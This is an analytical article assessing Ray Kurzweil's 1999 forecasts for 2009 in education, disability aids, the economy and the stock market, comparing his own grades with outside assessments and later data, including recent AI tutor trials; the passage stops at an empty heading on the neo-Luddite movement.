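# Ray Kurzweil's 1999 Predictions for 2009 on Education, Medicine, the Economy and Society

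## The 2009 chapter and how its predictions were graded

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that machines would match and then pass human intelligence during the twenty-first century. He devoted a chapter each to the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Chapter 9, on 2009, contains well over a hundred predictions. Somewhat fewer than half concern computers, communication, the arts and philosophy. The rest are about schools, disabled people, business, politics, war and medicine, subjects that take more than a knowledge of computers to forecast.

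By 1999 Kurzweil had been building and selling inventions for more than twenty years. In 1976 his first major company, Kurzweil Computer Products, introduced a machine that read print aloud to blind people. His later companies sold music synthesisers, speech-recognition software and reading software for children with dyslexia. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

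The 2009 chapter describes its year in the present tense, as in "Individuals primarily use portable computers." It is divided into short sections by subject and closes with a dialogue between Kurzweil and Molly, an invented reader who questions him throughout the book. It gives few figures and no probabilities. Much of the chapter describes things as common, routine or popular, and most of the later dispute over its accuracy is about what would have to be true for such statements to count as correct.

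### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based the forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) writes that "fundamental measures of information technology follow predictable and exponential trajectories." These measures are capacity and price-performance (the amount of computing, storage or communication that a dollar buys). He argues that they grow exponentially because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. Each technique eventually reaches a limit, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s when engineers could no longer shrink them. Research then shifts to a successor, such as transistors and later integrated circuits, and the overall exponential curve continues. He counts Moore's law, the doubling of the components on a chip every two years, as the fifth such technique. He traces the curve back to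 the 1890 US census and calls it doubly exponential because its growth rate also rises.

If price-performance doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, in ten years. Kurzweil therefore describes the digital products of 2009 as about a thousand times as capable as products of the same price in 1999.

Getting from that factor to a claim about classrooms or hospitals takes several more steps. Kurzweil argues that one industry after another becomes an information technology and so comes under the law. Music, film and publishing had already done so, and medicine was following now that biologists had sequenced the human genome. He adds that war, peace, boom and recession do not disturb the trends, which would mean a forecaster need not predict them. But he also concedes that nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will win. At best, then, the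 law gives a date by which a device becomes possible at a given price. The chapter relies on Kurzweil's judgement to predict whether people will want the device, whether a school board will buy it and whether a teacher's job will change as a result.

### Kurzweil's own grades

In his October 2010 self-assessment, Kurzweil divided the chapter into 147 predictions and graded each one. He marked 115 (78%) correct as of the end of 2009, 12 (8%) "essentially correct", 17 (12%) partially correct and 3 (2%) wrong. The top two grades together cover 127 of the 147 predictions, or 86%, the figure he quotes most often. His grades for the six subjects furthest from computer hardware add up as follows.

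| Subject | Correct | Essentially correct | Partially correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| Disabilities | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Business and economics | 12 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| Politics and society | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Warfare | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Health and medicine | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| These six subjects | 56 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 77 |
| The other four subjects | 59 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 70 |

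Kurzweil gave himself full marks on 73% of the predictions in these six subjects and on 84% of the others. We would expect such a difference if the law is more useful for predicting machines than institutions, but a gap of eleven points between groups this small could be chance. All three of the misses he admits are also in the six subjects. Two are the forecasts that people would dictate most text and that a certain American company would be worth a trillion dollars. The third is long-distance "intelligent roads" whose sensors would guide the car. Kurzweil judged these about ten years off, but developers of self-driving cars have since put the sensors and software in the vehicle instead.

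The grades are sometimes inconsistent. The forecast about dictated text appears twice, in nearly the same words, but is graded partially correct under computers and wrong under education. The forecast of telephones that translate speech is graded essentially correct under communication and correct under disabilities. These inconsistencies hardly change the totals, but they suggest that a prediction could often have been graded one step higher or lower.

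The number of predictions is not fixed either. In January 2010 Kurzweil put his score at 102 out of 108. Nine months later the total had grown by 39 to 147, and the success rate had dropped from 94% to 86%. In the overview of his October essay, he does not explain the change. The most likely cause is that he divided the text more finely the second time. Seven of the 147 entries begin in the middle of a sentence. For example, a single sentence saying that telephone calls are mostly wireless and routinely include moving pictures is counted as two predictions. Kurzweil marks all seven of these entries correct. But he counts a long passage on computerised assistants, which includes an opinion poll and two named personalities, as one prediction. Because the divisions are so uneven, the percentage correct can shift by several points without any change in what the chapter forecast.

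### Late but "essentially correct"

The twelve "essentially correct" predictions had not come true by the end of 2009, but Kurzweil expected them to within one or a few years. He defends the grade by arguing that the book made its forecasts by decade, not by year, and that his critics had thought he was wrong by decades or centuries rather than slightly early.

Kurzweil illustrates the point with the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the test by 2029. In Kurzweil's film, a computer character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil says that Kapor would win the bet in that case, but that the future would still have followed Kurzweil's vision, because Kapor never argued that the date should be 2033.

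This argument is reasonable when the dispute is over whether something will happen at all and there is a trend to measure the delay against. Supercomputers are the best example among the twelve. Kurzweil predicted that they would reach 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second) by 2009. IBM's Roadrunner, which he cites as already running, reached a little over one petaflop, and IBM planned to start up a 20-petaflop successor in 2012. Supercomputer speeds were growing so fast that being three years late meant falling short by roughly a factor of twenty, but anyone could estimate the likely delay from the trend.

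Most of the twelve predictions have no such curve. Eight fall under education, business and warfare. One of these is that schools increasingly rely on software for instruction while teachers attend mainly to motivation and well-being. No series of measurements shows when teachers will hand over instruction to software. Saying in 2010 that such a change is "a few years off" is a new forecast, so a grade that depends on it is provisional.

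The appeal to decades is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's reasons for forecasting. He writes in the same essay that most inventions fail because their inventors get the timing wrong, and he began collecting data so that his products would suit the world when they launched. An inventor who planned for the conditions of 2009 but did not meet them until 2012 would have made that mistake.

Kurzweil put some limit on the category, since he marked predictions as wrong if he thought they were still ten years away. The twelve predictions have drawn more attention than they merit, because his score would still be 78% without them. The larger disagreement is over the 115 predictions he calls simply correct.

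### The volunteer assessment

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, carried out the most systematic outside check. Dissatisfied with the ratings he had found online, he began by judging ten randomly chosen predictions himself (Armstrong, 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*). He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then recruited other people to judge predictions.

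A companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), describes the method. Armstrong broke the predictions into 172 separate statements and asked for help on Less Wrong, a discussion forum, and on a futurology section of Reddit. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted ratings. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, false. They produced 531 ratings in total, between 10 and 172 each.

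Armstrong told volunteers to judge the predictions against the United States in 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years. They were not to mark a prediction down for being obvious, but they were to ask whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. They also had to decide for themselves what a reader in 1999 would have understood by "many", "most" or "routinely", and they were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt.

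Of the 531 ratings, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and about 12% were undecided. The volunteers chose plain "true" or "false" for 59% of the ratings. A parallel group on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for volunteer work, was harsher, with 30% of its 204 ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". In May 2020 he published a repeat of the exercise for the book's 2019 predictions, which did considerably worse, with more than half rated plainly false.

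The sample of nine people was small, and one of them, Olivia Schaefer, supplied nearly a third of the ratings by assessing all 172 statements. The result does not depend on her, however, because averaging by person instead of by rating made very little difference. The Youtopia figure is weaker evidence because those volunteers chose which statements to rate, and most statements received only one opinion. In the discussion under the results, one reader suggested that the volunteers might not have known about the newest products, or that Kurzweil might have thought technologies were more widespread than they were, but nobody tested either idea.

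Some of the gap between 42% and Kurzweil's 86% arises because the two assessments divided the chapter into predictions differently, though this did not always count against him. One volunteer recalled marking the statement about intelligent roads false and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, true, whereas Kurzweil had graded the two together as wrong. Lateness cannot explain much of the gap either, since Armstrong's volunteers already allowed two years' grace and the predictions Kurzweil classed as late make up only 8% of his list. Most of the remaining difference comes from how the graders interpreted the wording. Armstrong's rules pushed doubtful cases away from "true", so his figures measure how much of the chapter a reader in 1999 could safely have relied on, while Kurzweil's are closer to measuring how much of it can be defended afterwards.

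Neither figure shows how hard the predictions were to get right. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked how to calculate the chance rate for such varied statements, the discussion produced no method.

### The dispute over wording

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2010 that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that hardly any outcome could refute them. Alex Knapp made a similar complaint in *Forbes* in 2012. Kurzweil usually replies that his critics select the misses. He describes one commentator who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out almost all of the 127 he counts as successes. That is a fair objection to a list of eight predictions, but it doesn't apply to the volunteer assessment, which covered every statement in random order.

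Kurzweil's own discussions of individual predictions contain much that critics can use against his grades. He marks as correct his prediction that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, but begins his discussion by acknowledging that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calling. He also marks as correct the prediction that computers would routinely recognise their owners' faces, while describing such systems as "not widely used yet". His evidence that personal computers are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" includes music players worn on the sleeve and a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets.

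Kurzweil has a point that a smartphone counts as a personal computer. Although it was sold as a phone in 2009, it was a computer in every sense that mattered in 1999. But a phone in a jacket pocket is not embedded in the jacket. In all three cases, the book predicted how widely people would use a technology, and Kurzweil graded the prediction on whether the technology existed in 2009, which is an easier test to pass.

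Some predictions are less open to interpretation. The claim that people mainly use portable computers could be tested against sales figures, which supported it. In the third quarter of 2008, makers shipped 38.6 million laptops and 38.5 million desktops worldwide. The three predictions that Kurzweil marks wrong were just as easy to test, because one used the word "most", one gave a sum of money and one described a kind of road as being in use.

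## Education and aids for disabled people

### The forecast classroom

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 students of all ages would typically own a thin tablet computer weighing under a pound. They would use it by speaking or with a pencil-shaped pointer, and would dictate most of their text. Intelligent courseware, teaching software that adapts to the learner, would be "a common means of learning", and distance learning would be commonplace. Most children would still learn in a group with a human teacher, but schools would increasingly rely on software, leaving teachers to focus on motivation, well-being and social skills.

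American schools had plenty of computers in 2009, but pupils had to share them. Gray, Thomas and Lewis (2010) surveyed a national sample of teachers in the winter and spring of 2009 for *Teachers' Use of Educational Technology in U.S. Public Schools*. They found that 97% of teachers had at least one computer in the classroom every day, with 5.3 students to each computer. Just over half could also bring in computers from elsewhere, which lowers the ratio to 1.7, though several teachers may have counted the same shared machines. Handheld devices came closest to the tablet Kurzweil predicted, but only 4% of teachers had them in the classroom every day, and another 8% could get them when needed.

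Kurzweil graded his forecast of a computer for every student essentially correct. His main evidence is a 2006 survey in which 97% of college undergraduates owned a computer, but his forecast covered "students of all ages". He also counts smartphones and points to the iPad, which went on sale in April 2010 and weighed a pound and a half. Apple's first tablet under a pound, the iPad mini, followed in late 2012. Only 45% of schools had a computer for each student in the 2019–20 school year, according to an article carried by the television station KEYT, and many of these computers were cheap laptops with keyboards. Kurzweil admitted that his forecast about dictated text was wrong but thought it could plausibly come true within ten years. By 2020, phones had offered free dictation for most of a decade, but people still typed most of what they wrote.

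Teachers in 2009 used computers largely for their own work. Gray and colleagues found that 96% used word processors at least sometimes, 80% used software for student records and 63% used software for presentations. In Kurzweil's favour, among teachers to whom the question applied, 61% in low-poverty schools and 83% in high-poverty schools said that their students at least sometimes used technology to learn or practise basic skills. Practice software was common, although the survey did not cover whether it adapted to the learner. Kurzweil's grade of partially correct for courseware seems fair.

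Kurzweil predicted that many children would teach themselves to read on their computers before starting school. He marks this correct, partly because 9% of four-year-olds could read books on their own, but that figure includes children whose parents taught them.

Distance learning is the strongest of the classroom forecasts. Kurzweil cites a report by the Sloan Consortium, an association for online education, which found that almost 3.5 million students, nearly 20% of those in American higher education, took at least one online course in the fall of 2006. Their number had grown by 9.7% in a year, compared with 1.5% for all students. Federal figures for 2007–08 are similar: about 20% of undergraduates took at least one distance course, though only about 4% took their whole programme that way. One student in five is enough to call distance learning "commonplace". In the fall of 2021, after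 the pandemic had forced most colleges online for a time, 61% of undergraduates took at least one distance course.

### Software compared with teachers

Kurzweil's boldest prediction about schools was that by 2009 "recent controversial studies" would have shown that students learn basic skills such as reading and maths "just as readily" from interactive software as from human teachers, particularly when each teacher has more than one student. He predicted that critics would have attacked the studies, but that most students and parents would have accepted the idea for years. He later graded the whole passage correct.

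Kurzweil cites two papers, one on reading software for students with attention disorders and one on software for young children at risk of falling behind in reading, and concludes that software can benefit such students. This is a weaker claim than his prediction, because a program can help a pupil who also has a teacher without being able to do the teacher's job. Elsewhere in the essay he presents the first paper as an example of research by Kurzweil Educational Systems, a company he founded. He also mentions schools that were experimenting with replacing teachers for some skills, and a prediction in a *Science* article that "social robots" would become common in teaching. He offers no evidence about what parents believed.

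The US Department of Education had meanwhile paid for a much larger test, which Congress had ordered. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) describes the first year. Companies submitted 160 products and the department chose 16, partly for earlier evidence that they worked. Twelve had won or been nominated for awards. The researchers recruited 132 schools in 33 districts, mostly poorer than average, and within each school they randomly assigned volunteer teachers either to use a product or to teach as usual. More than 400 teachers and 9,424 students took part. The students took tests in fall 2004 and spring 2005.

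| Subject | Students | Average score with software | Average score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, first grade | 2,619 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Reading, fourth grade | 2,265 | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Maths, sixth grade | 3,136 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra, mostly ninth grade | 1,404 | 37.3% | 38.1% |

The first three rows use a scale from 1 to 99 on which the national average is 50, and the algebra row gives the percentage of correct answers. None of the differences is statistically significant. Those in the first three rows are between 0.02 and 0.07 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely students' scores are spread), which would move an average student up by about one to three percentiles.

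Teachers did not consistently get better results from the software in their second year of using it. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) found that the software's effect improved in algebra, worsened in sixth-grade maths and did not change significantly in reading. Of the ten products evaluated separately, only LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading program, raised scores significantly, by about two points on the 99-point scale.

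The trial's finding of "no difference" does not confirm Kurzweil's forecast that software would equal teachers, because both groups had a teacher and students spent only about a tenth of their lesson time on the software. Even if the software had taught them nothing, losing that time might have lowered their scores too little for the researchers to detect. The trial does count against the commercial courseware of the time, since some of the most promising products on the market made almost no difference to test scores.

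The study by Dynarski and colleagues also bears on Kurzweil's forecast about the teacher's role. Classroom observers found that when students were using the software, teachers lectured less and spent more time helping individuals. In sixth-grade maths, they led the whole class in 16% of the observed intervals, compared with 66% in the ordinary classrooms. This is part of the change Kurzweil described, but the teachers were still teaching the subject by giving hints and pointing out key ideas.

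Controversy did follow, but over a study that found no benefit. THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007), subtitled "Are the Numbers Flawed?", noted that the teachers were new to the products and had received an average of 7.5 hours of training.

Better support for Kurzweil comes from research on intelligent tutoring systems, programs that track what each student knows and choose problems and hints to match. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* pooled 26 reports on school maths from 1997 to 2010. Most compared a tutoring system with ordinary lessons, and the systems had no negative effect and perhaps a small positive one. Chapman, writing for Washington State University, describes a larger analysis of more than 100 studies. It found that the software was about as effective as a human teaching one student or a small group, and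 more effective than a human teaching a larger group. This closely matches Kurzweil's remark about the ratio of students to teachers.

Kulik and Fletcher (2017), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations across 50 evaluations, enough to lift an average student to the 75th percentile, but the gain varied greatly depending on whether the evaluators used a standardised test or one developed locally. The federal researchers used standardised tests. So by 2009 there was a reasonable case, better than the one Kurzweil made in his essay, that good tutoring software could match a teacher with a full class. But a school that bought an award-winning package could not count on that result, and still no evidence supports his claim that most parents had accepted the idea for years.

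### AI tutors in 2025 and 2026

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors directly with human tutors. The 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor or watching unrelated videos. Before and after the hour, each person answered 27 questions of the kind used in the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. The AI tutors were general-purpose language models with simple instructions. Their students gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about 1.7 extra correct answers.

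The researchers counted the two kinds of tutoring as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 4.09 points of zero. It ran from 2.18 points in favour of the humans to 1.03 in favour of the AI, well within that limit. Equivalence also held for the maths questions alone, but not for the verbal ones. Kurzweil had expected software to do best against teachers with more than one student, and here it matched tutors who had only one. However, the result comes from a single hour with young adults, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform over a year with a class of nine-year-olds.

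A smaller trial in schools shows how teachers and software might divide the work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by the LearnLM Team at Google and the tutoring platform Eedi (2025), reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When pupils got a maths question wrong, some typed back and forth with a human tutor and others with LearnLM, a language model that Google had adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it was sent. In the LearnLM group, 66.2% of pupils answered the first question of the next topic correctly, compared with 60.7% of those with human tutors alone. The 5.5-point advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4.

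The tutors approved about three-quarters of the model's messages unchanged or after changing only one or two characters. When they did step in, 44% of their edits altered the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and another 20% altered the tone. This is quite close to Kurzweil's forecast for 2009, with software explaining the maths and an adult keeping the child motivated.

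Without an adult involved, many pupils barely use an AI tutor. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that randomly assigned students to practise maths on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what other research had found for Khan Academy practice. LA School Report, which names the researchers as Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, says the gain was likely no larger because students consulted Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised and after only 17% of their mistakes. Pupils also made little use of an AI reading tutor in a Stanford study of two school districts, reported by K-12 Dive. They averaged 2.18 minutes a week in one district and 5.23 in the other, although the tutor's maker recommended 30.

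A few schools work as Kurzweil predicted. At Alpha School, a private chain that began in Texas, children learn academic subjects from software for about two hours a day, and adults called guides focus on motivating them. Teachers still teach the lessons in almost all other schools, sixteen years after Kurzweil graded this forecast essentially correct.

### Four aids for disabled people

Kurzweil had worked on reading machines since the 1970s and knew this subject better than any other in the chapter. He forecast that disabled people would be "rapidly overcoming their handicaps" with intelligent technology, and described the devices in some detail.

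The first is a print-to-speech reader for blind people, which Kurzweil expected to be "very small, inexpensive" and palm-sized. The K-NFB Reader Mobile, which his company developed with the National Federation of the Blind, came out in 2008 and ran on a Nokia phone weighing four ounces. The user photographed a page, and the software recognised the text and read it aloud in a synthetic voice. It could also read signs and downloaded documents. The forecast was right about everything except the price. The software cost about $1,600 and the phone several hundred dollars more. Kurzweil gives no sales figures. An iPhone version followed in 2014 for about $100, and in 2017 Microsoft released a free app, Seeing AI, that does much the same. By 2026, phone apps of this kind can also describe a scene and answer questions about it.

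Kurzweil forecast devices that would use GPS to help blind people find their way and avoid physical obstacles. The navigation part had come true by 2009. Trekker, for example, combined a satellite receiver with maps and a synthetic voice to plan routes and tell users where they were. But GPS is accurate only to within a few metres and cannot detect obstacles such as a parked bicycle. Kurzweil says devices for both functions were on the market, but his two examples of obstacle detection were still in development. Phones with built-in screen readers now give blind people spoken walking directions at no extra cost, and some can detect people and doors ahead. Most blind people who travel alone still rely on a white cane or a guide dog to detect what is directly in front of them.

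Kurzweil expected that by 2009 deaf people would commonly carry "listening machines" that turned speech into text or animated signing as someone spoke. He thought these would eliminate the main communication handicap of deafness. Dragon NaturallySpeaking offered the necessary speech recognition in 2009, but its makers sold it mainly for dictation, in which one person speaks clearly into a nearby microphone. Following a conversation among several people is much harder. Kurzweil graded this forecast partially correct because nobody had yet adapted the product for deaf people. Google released Live Transcribe, a free captioning app for Android phones, in 2019, and Apple added live captions to the iPhone in 2022. Captions are now easy to get, about ten years later than he predicted, though noise and overlapping voices still cause errors. Animated signing remains far less common.

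The last of the four is the "walking machine", a computer-controlled brace that would let paraplegic people walk and climb stairs. Kurzweil marks it correct, but his first example, the iBot, is a wheelchair and did not let its user walk. It climbed stairs by rotating its two pairs of powered wheels over each other, and it could balance on one pair to raise its user to standing eye level. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in early 2009, and another company did not bring out a new version until 2019.

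His other two examples, HAL and eLEGS, are worn on the legs. HAL, a Japanese robotic suit, detected faint electrical signals on the skin when the wearer tried to move, then moved the joint with a motor. These signals are weakest or absent in people whose spinal cords are completely severed. Berkeley Bionics unveiled eLEGS in October 2010. American regulators first approved a powered exoskeleton for home use in 2014, and in 2024 Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, set a price of about $91,000 for one. Paraplegic people now walk with these machines, usually slowly and on crutches, but most still use wheelchairs every day.

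### "Mere inconveniences"

Kurzweil predicted that, with these devices, disabled people would "routinely describe their disabilities as mere inconveniences" by 2009, and technology would have become "the great leveler". He graded this correct, citing two blind people as evidence: Laura Sloate, who managed a Wall Street firm and had called blindness a "minor, minor impairment", and David Paterson, who had become governor of New York. He also wrote that blind people were "routinely taking every category of jobs".

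Employment figures are a good test of whether anything had given disabled people equal opportunities, though they do not measure how people describe their disabilities. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 19.2% of disabled people aged 16 and over had a job in 2009, compared with 64.5% of other people. Many of the disabled people in these figures are past retirement age, which widens the gap, but the bureau finds a large gap in every age group. The recession cannot explain the gap either, because the rate for disabled people was still only 19.3% in 2019, after a long recovery and a decade of smartphones.

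Disabled people's employment rate has risen since then, to 22.7% in 2024, compared with 65.5% for people without disabilities. Economists attribute part of the rise to working from home, so technology has probably helped. But video calls and shared documents, which other people use too, may have helped more than any of the four devices.

Attitudes toward disability are harder to measure, and Kurzweil cites no survey of them. Decades before 2009, the National Federation of the Blind was already arguing that blindness need be no more than a nuisance for people with training and opportunity. Kurzweil partly credits the federation's campaigning for changing how people see blindness. It is hard to tell how much of any change came from technology.

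### Kurzweil's own products as evidence

In seven of the ten discussions of disability, Kurzweil supports his grade at least partly with a product from one of his current or former companies, or from a successor to one. The K-NFB Reader Mobile appears in five. He does the same in nine of the 21 discussions of education, where he relies on the Kurzweil 3000, which reads text aloud to children with dyslexia while highlighting the words; an e-book program called Blio; and speech software from Nuance, the successor to his first major company. He usually discloses the connection.

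Kurzweil's products are good evidence that he understood the field. In the 1990s he forecast a palm-sized reading machine, and in 2008 his company was selling one, which few forecasters could have done. Some of these forecasts were therefore partly plans that he could carry out.

As with mobile video calls, though, the existence of a product does not show that many people used it. Kurzweil forecast that preschool and elementary school children would "routinely" read with print-to-speech software until their own reading caught up. He grades this forecast correct and describes the Kurzweil 3000 and Blio, but gives no figure for how many children used either. To show that teachers welcomed such software, he cites a survey in which 63% of them thought the Kurzweil 3000 had improved their students' skills. Only ten of the teachers had students who used it several times a week or more. He also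 cites a study of Accelerated Reader, a program that mainly quizzes children on books they have already read.

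## The economy, the financial crisis and public attitudes

Kurzweil predicted that the ten years to 2009 would bring "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", interrupted only by "occasional corrections". He attributed this to the "knowledge content" of products and services, meaning that a growing share of what people pay for would be software, design and other information. He expected the greatest gains to continue to be in the stock market. He wrote this during a long American boom. In early 2009, the blog Raritania called the forecast "utter nonsense" and blamed it on the thinking of that boom.

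Alex Knapp attacked a blunter version of this prediction in *Forbes*. He quotes Kurzweil as writing that advances in computing "have resulted in continued economic expansion", and comments, "Wrong in every way." The New Atlantis reprinted the passage with approval. The sentence Knapp quotes is not in Chapter 9. It apparently comes from the time line at the back of the book, which condenses the chapter's forecasts and omits the mention of corrections, so the chapter's wording is the fairer test.

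### Two recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, counts two in this period. The first, from March to November 2001, was mild and followed the collapse of internet shares. The second began in December 2007, as house prices fell and banks discovered that many mortgages and the securities based on them were worth far less than they had paid. It lasted until June 2009, longer than any recession since the 1930s. Output fell by about 4%, and unemployment rose from 5% to a peak of 10% in October 2009. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 57% between October 2007 and March 2009.

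Kurzweil still marks the forecast correct. His evidence is a table of real GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the economy produces in a year. Real GDP rises from $10.78 trillion in 1999 to $12.99 trillion in 2009, in 2005 dollars, falling only in the last year. The figures are accurate, but the growth they show is much less impressive than that of the previous decade.

| Growth in US real GDP | 1989–1999 | 1999–2009 |
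|---|---|---|
| Total | 37% | 20% |
| Total, per year | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Per person | 21% | 9.5% |
| Per person, per year | 1.9% | 0.9% |

About half of the economic growth after 1999 came from population growth. Output per person fell in both 2008 and 2009, and ended the decade below its 2005 level. The 2001 recession doesn't show up in the yearly totals because it was short enough that the economy still grew 1% over that year as a whole. Median household income, adjusted for inflation, was about 5% lower in 2009 than in 1999.

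On the stock market, a "correction" usually means a fall of 10% to 20%. The word has no set definition for a whole economy, but a definition that included the worst downturn in seventy years would include almost any downturn. A reader in 1999 would have expected conditions like those of the 1990s to continue. "Partially correct" would be a fairer grade, since the economy did grow and productivity rose quickly until about 2004, largely because of information technology.

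Kurzweil also argues that GDP misses most of the improvement in products. He estimates that the memory and processing power of a 2009 iPhone would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 1999. GDP does leave out most of the value of free services such as online maps. But American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s, so his table already includes part of the gain. The figures for the 1990s have the same gap, so it can explain the slowdown only if the missing value grew much faster after 1999 than before.

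The forecast's deeper problem is its assumption that steady improvement in computers would protect the economy from a serious recession. The law of accelerating returns gives no reason to expect that, although Kurzweil was right that recessions do not stop computers from improving. Knapp suggested that computing may even have made possible the financial instruments behind the collapse. Banks did need computers to price bundles of thousands of mortgages, but they also needed careless lenders, generous credit ratings and a lot of borrowed money, so computing was at most one cause among several.

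### Share prices and the trillion-dollar company

Kurzweil grades his stock market forecast as partially correct. He says shares did better than bonds and property, which "had significant losses". For American investors this is wrong. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2009, the S&P 500 lost about 9%, even with dividends reinvested, while a broad index of American bonds returned about 85%. House prices in twenty large cities were still about 45% higher than at the start of 2000, despite the crash.

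Kurzweil's own comparison uses the Dow Jones index, which began 1999 below 10,000 and ended 2009 above that level. This period covers eleven years, and the index rose sharply in the first. It had reached about 11,500 by the end of 1999 and fell over the next ten years. The forecast also fails the profit test in *Assessing Kurzweil*, since an investor who believed it in 1999 would have done better with a savings account.

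Kurzweil was still optimistic about shares after the internet bubble burst. Kurzweil (2001) opens *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by promising readers a collective $40 trillion for understanding the essay. In his explanation, which Molloy (2001) copied to a mailing list in *Kurzweil Predicts*, Kurzweil argues that investors assume linear growth. If they assumed exponential growth instead, he says, share prices "should triple", adding $40 trillion to the $20 trillion already in the markets.

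TCS Daily (2005) linked this argument to the equity premium, the extra return that shares have historically earned over safe bonds. If investors keep underestimating growth, shares are too cheap, which might explain part of that premium. However, rapid progress does not necessarily enrich shareholders, because competition can pass the gains to customers through lower prices, as it did with personal computers. The S&P 500 took about twenty years to triple from its early 2001 level.

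The chapter also gives a stock tip as a riddle, saying that a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon line" (the old boundary between Pennsylvania and Maryland) has passed a trillion dollars in market value. Kurzweil later explained that he meant Microsoft, "somewhat tongue-in-cheek". In the closing dialogue, Molly has bought the shares and is delighted. A real investor who bought Microsoft shares at the end of 1999 had lost nearly half the money ten years later, before dividends. Kurzweil marked the forecast wrong, but noted that PetroChina had briefly passed a trillion in 2007 and joked that Beijing is also west of the Mississippi. Microsoft was then worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars.

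Apple became the first American company worth a trillion dollars in August 2018, but its headquarters are too far south to fit the riddle. Amazon, which is based in Seattle, fits the riddle and reached a trillion dollars a month later. Microsoft followed in April 2019, about ten years after the predicted date.

### Falling prices and online sales

Kurzweil predicted that price deflation would worry economists in the early 2000s, but that they would quickly realise "it was a good thing". Economists did worry, and in November 2002 Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, gave a well-known speech on preventing deflation. But prices in general kept rising. The economy-wide price index in Kurzweil's own table rises every year, and by more than a quarter over the decade. Consumer prices did fall slightly in 2009, when oil became cheaper and demand collapsed, but economists did not welcome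 it.

Kurzweil distinguishes this kind of deflation from deflation caused by better technology. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year, yet the industry's revenue grows because people find new uses for cheaper products. The distinction is sound, and falling prices need not shrink an industry. But households spend far more on housing, medical care and education than on computers, and those prices were rising. He grades the forecast partially correct and concedes that most economists had not accepted his view.

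Kurzweil marks as correct his prediction that "at least half of all transactions are conducted online". His main evidence is currency trading, which the Bank for International Settlements put at $3.2 trillion a day in 2007. He estimated that it had reached $6.4 trillion or more by 2010, though the bank's survey for that year found $4.0 trillion. Most of this trading is between financial institutions. Right after the prediction, the chapter describes computerised assistants that help people find information and buy things, so a reader in 1999 would have taken "transactions" to mean ordinary purchases.

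According to the US Census Bureau, only about 4% of retail sales took place online in 2009. Manufacturers received orders for 42% of their shipments electronically that year, often through automated links with regular customers, and the share rose to about two-thirds by 2018. Online sales were still only about 16% of retail in 2025, so the forecast is now true for manufacturers but far from true for retailers.

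The assistants, with their "animated personalities", had not arrived by 2009. Rad Geek (2009) pointed out in *Claim Chowder* that many people were booking travel online by then, but that nobody did it by talking to an animated agent, because a plain website was quicker. He thought that programmers could perhaps have built such agents if they had spent the decade on them, but that customers had no use for them.

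Kurzweil did better on the sale of books, music, videos and games as files. He forecast that most such purchases would involve no physical object, and he grades that forecast as essentially correct. *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (33rd Square, 2012) reports that he later defined this grade as covering predictions that came true by 2011. Recorded music in the United States just qualifies, since digital sales passed half of revenue that year. Books do not qualify, because Americans still buy far more of them in print than as files.

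### The neo-Luddite movement

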